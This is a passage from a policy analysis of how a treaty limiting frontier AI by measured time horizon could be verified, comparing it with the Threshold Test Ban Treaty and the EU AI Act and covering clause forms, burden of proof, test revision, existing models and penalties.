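The protocols kept the 150-kiloton limit but added two lower levels that trigger inspection. Above 35 kilotons, the other side can inspect the site, and above 50 it can measure the shock wave. The committee expected these levels to be harder to monitor than the main limit. But they still make serious cheating much more difficult, because a country that cheats has to make a large explosion look smaller than 35 kilotons instead of just under 150. In the same proportions, a treaty with a 40-hour limit would let inspectors examine a model above about 9 hours and run their own full tests above about 13.

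Even after these changes, the committee thought the Soviet Union could slightly exceed 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it. The two sides had already reached an understanding, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. This tolerance suits explosions better than models, because a 155-kiloton test is over in an instant, while people can keep copying and improving a model that is slightly above the limit.

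Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mainly on disputes within the US government over whether to limit testing at all, and argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in the measurements. After allowing for ordinary scatter, they found all the Soviet tests consistent with yields of 150 kilotons or less. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, likewise describes verification as partly political, because governments must decide how much risk to accept and which violations matter. Van der Vink directed that study, so the two sources are not independent. But their argument is convincing, because a known remedy for the bias went unused for more than a decade.

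AI negotiators should therefore calibrate their test before the limit takes effect, without waiting for ratification. Both countries' inspectors could run the test on the same open-weight models and compare results without revealing secrets. AI negotiators have less time than the nuclear negotiators, whose long dispute was tolerable because both countries had said in 1976 that they would respect the nuclear limit in the meantime.

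### Four forms of clause

Negotiators could also write the clause so that less depends on one number. The wording in these examples is invented:

| Form | Example | Who settles a doubtful case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical score | No model may exceed a 40-hour time horizon on the agreed test | Inspectors, by applying the test's rules | Developers can aim for a low score instead of a safe model |
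| Described standard | No model may be able to do most of the research at a leading AI company | A panel of experts | Experts from rival countries may disagree |
| Presumption | A model that measures above 11.6 hours counts as prohibited unless its developer proves otherwise | The treaty body, after hearing the developer | The developer controls most of the evidence |
| Convening trigger | If a model measures above 11.6 hours, the parties shall meet within 14 days | The parties, by negotiation | Nothing stops while they talk |

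*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four criteria for comparing treaty conditions. The first is accuracy, which means that a condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to game it. The second is verifiability, which means that there is no doubt about whether anyone has met the condition. The other two are how much sovereignty states keep and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke notes that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify.

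A numerical score is the most verifiable of the four forms but may miss much of what matters. A described standard can be more accurate. For example, a panel could apply Clymer and colleagues' comparison between losing AI agents and losing half the researchers, although nobody can directly observe how the two losses compare. A presumption uses a number, which works quickly, but leaves a chance to correct the result. A convening trigger preserves the most sovereignty, and the parties can set it low because a false alarm leads only to a meeting. The trigger would be much stronger if the developer had to stop using the model until the parties had met.

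Finke wrote about when states should relax a limit on training compute, and in his main scenario he ranks accuracy above verifiability. This order makes sense for relaxing a limit, because the limit stays in place while the parties argue about whether the condition holds. But a model may stay in use while the parties argue over whether to prohibit it, so verifiability deserves more weight in that case. Finke considers capability limits possible in principle, but he points out that nobody has described levels of ability in a way that withstands deliberate gaming, and he sees promise in restrictions that are easier to verify.

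The EU's AI Act already combines a standard described in words with a presumption based on training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission can assess this with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which lets officials classify most large models without testing them.

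Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets this condition, or once it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands unless it convinces the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It then considers criteria such as the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

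Treaty drafters could copy this structure, in which the compute figure allows a quick decision and the capability criteria cover models that the figure misses. The standard would have to change, because "the most advanced models" improve every year and a prohibition needs a fixed level. Mistakes are also less serious under the Act, where classification brings duties such as testing and reporting incidents. Under a treaty, a developer could lose its model because of a wrong presumption.

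### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which would happen often with time horizons. If developers have to prove that their models are below 40 hours, the pass mark is 11.6 hours. If inspectors have to prove that a model is above 40 hours, and the measurement can be off by the same factor in either direction, they can act only when the model measures more than about 138 hours. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so inspectors using them could never prove a violation.

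This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, which also knows the model best. Even if the model fails many tests, that should not be enough to meet the burden unless the developer has handed over its best scaffolds and settings. But when one state accuses another of hiding an undeclared model, the accuser should have to present some evidence before it can demand an inspection, because no state can prove that it has no such model.

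Between 11.6 and 138 hours, a twelvefold range equivalent to more than a year of progress, neither side can use the test to show that it is right. Food inspectors handle doubtful results in two steps. Nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter, occurs naturally in some animals, so the threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of zero. In OIML's example, a laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 micrograms per litre or more and then runs a confirmation procedure. An AI inspectorate could similarly give every model a standard test and reserve fine-tuning, larger token budgets and extra tasks for models with doubtful results.

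### Changing the test without changing the limit

Models have saturated test after test of AI research ability, so inspectors would have to replace the official test regularly. The treaty could put the limit in its main text and the test in an annex that a technical body can revise. A new test can still change the effective limit by accident. METR's larger suite raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%, so a treaty that kept its limit at 40 hours would have tightened it to about 26 hours on the old scale. To convert the limit, inspectors would have to run both versions on a range of reference models, because the ratio could differ from one model to another.

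Legislatures may resist letting a technical body change a treaty's terms. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's protocol let a joint US–Soviet commission change some of its provisions, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted changes to the essential monitoring rules to require the Senate's consent. The EU is more flexible. Article 51 of its AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold and benchmarks as technology develops. An AI treaty could let the technical body add tasks of an agreed kind on its own, but require the parties' approval for changes to the limit or the scoring rules.

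The clause also has to cover periods when no valid test exists. If developers bear the burden of proof, inspectors would stop issuing certificates, which would give developers a strong reason to help pay for new tasks. If inspectors bear it, the prohibition would lapse in practice until they had a new test.

### Models already above the limit

An 11.6-hour pass mark would catch a growing number of models that companies already sell, including Opus 4.6. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues extended the trend and projected that agents might complete software tasks that take a person a full working week by early 2027. Many models might exceed even the 40-hour limit by the time a treaty entered into force.

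Scher and colleagues exempt existing models from their compute cap, while Miotti and Wasil do not. An exemption is harder to defend under an ability limit, because it would cover models that the parties have just declared too dangerous to exist. A compromise would let companies keep serving these models to the public but forbid them to publish the weights, train the models further or use them to develop new ones. The treaty still could not control weights that are already public.

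An exemption for existing models also gives companies a reason to finish new ones before the treaty starts. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not take effect until 1976, and both sides could test larger weapons until then. According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States tested prototypes of new warheads and bombs with yields two to seven times the future limit. Negotiators of an AI treaty could prevent a similar rush by exempting only models in use on an earlier date, such as the day the talks began.

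The exemption would also favour whichever country is ahead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This lead makes their time horizon about 3.4 times as long, which is the same factor as the error in the worked example. China would have little reason to accept an exemption that preserved this gap, unless its own companies could build models up to the same level.

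### What happens after a finding

A ban on release would keep a model from the public, but its developer could still use it to build a successor. A ban on all use would prohibit that too. The developer could keep the weights encrypted, with the key divided between itself and the inspectorate, and get the model back if a later test cleared it. Thieves could still target the weights, and a copy made before the ban could still be running somewhere.

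Deletion removes the stored copy for good, but it also makes a mistake permanent, because nobody can retest a deleted model on appeal. The parties should therefore order deletion only when the evidence is very strong, and use milder measures when it is weaker:

| Measured time horizon | What inspectors can conclude | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11.6 hours | The model is very probably below the limit | Certificate |
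| 11.6 to 138 hours | They cannot tell | No publication of the weights and no use in AI research while they run further tests |
| Above 138 hours | The model is very probably above the limit | No use, sealed weights, and deletion if an appeal fails |

Under these rules, Anthropic could keep selling Opus 4.6 to most of its customers, so a false alarm would do much less damage than it would under a complete ban. The company could not use the model to develop its successors until further tests had narrowed the range. To enforce that restriction, inspectors would have to monitor research inside the company, which supporters of an ability limit had hoped to avoid.
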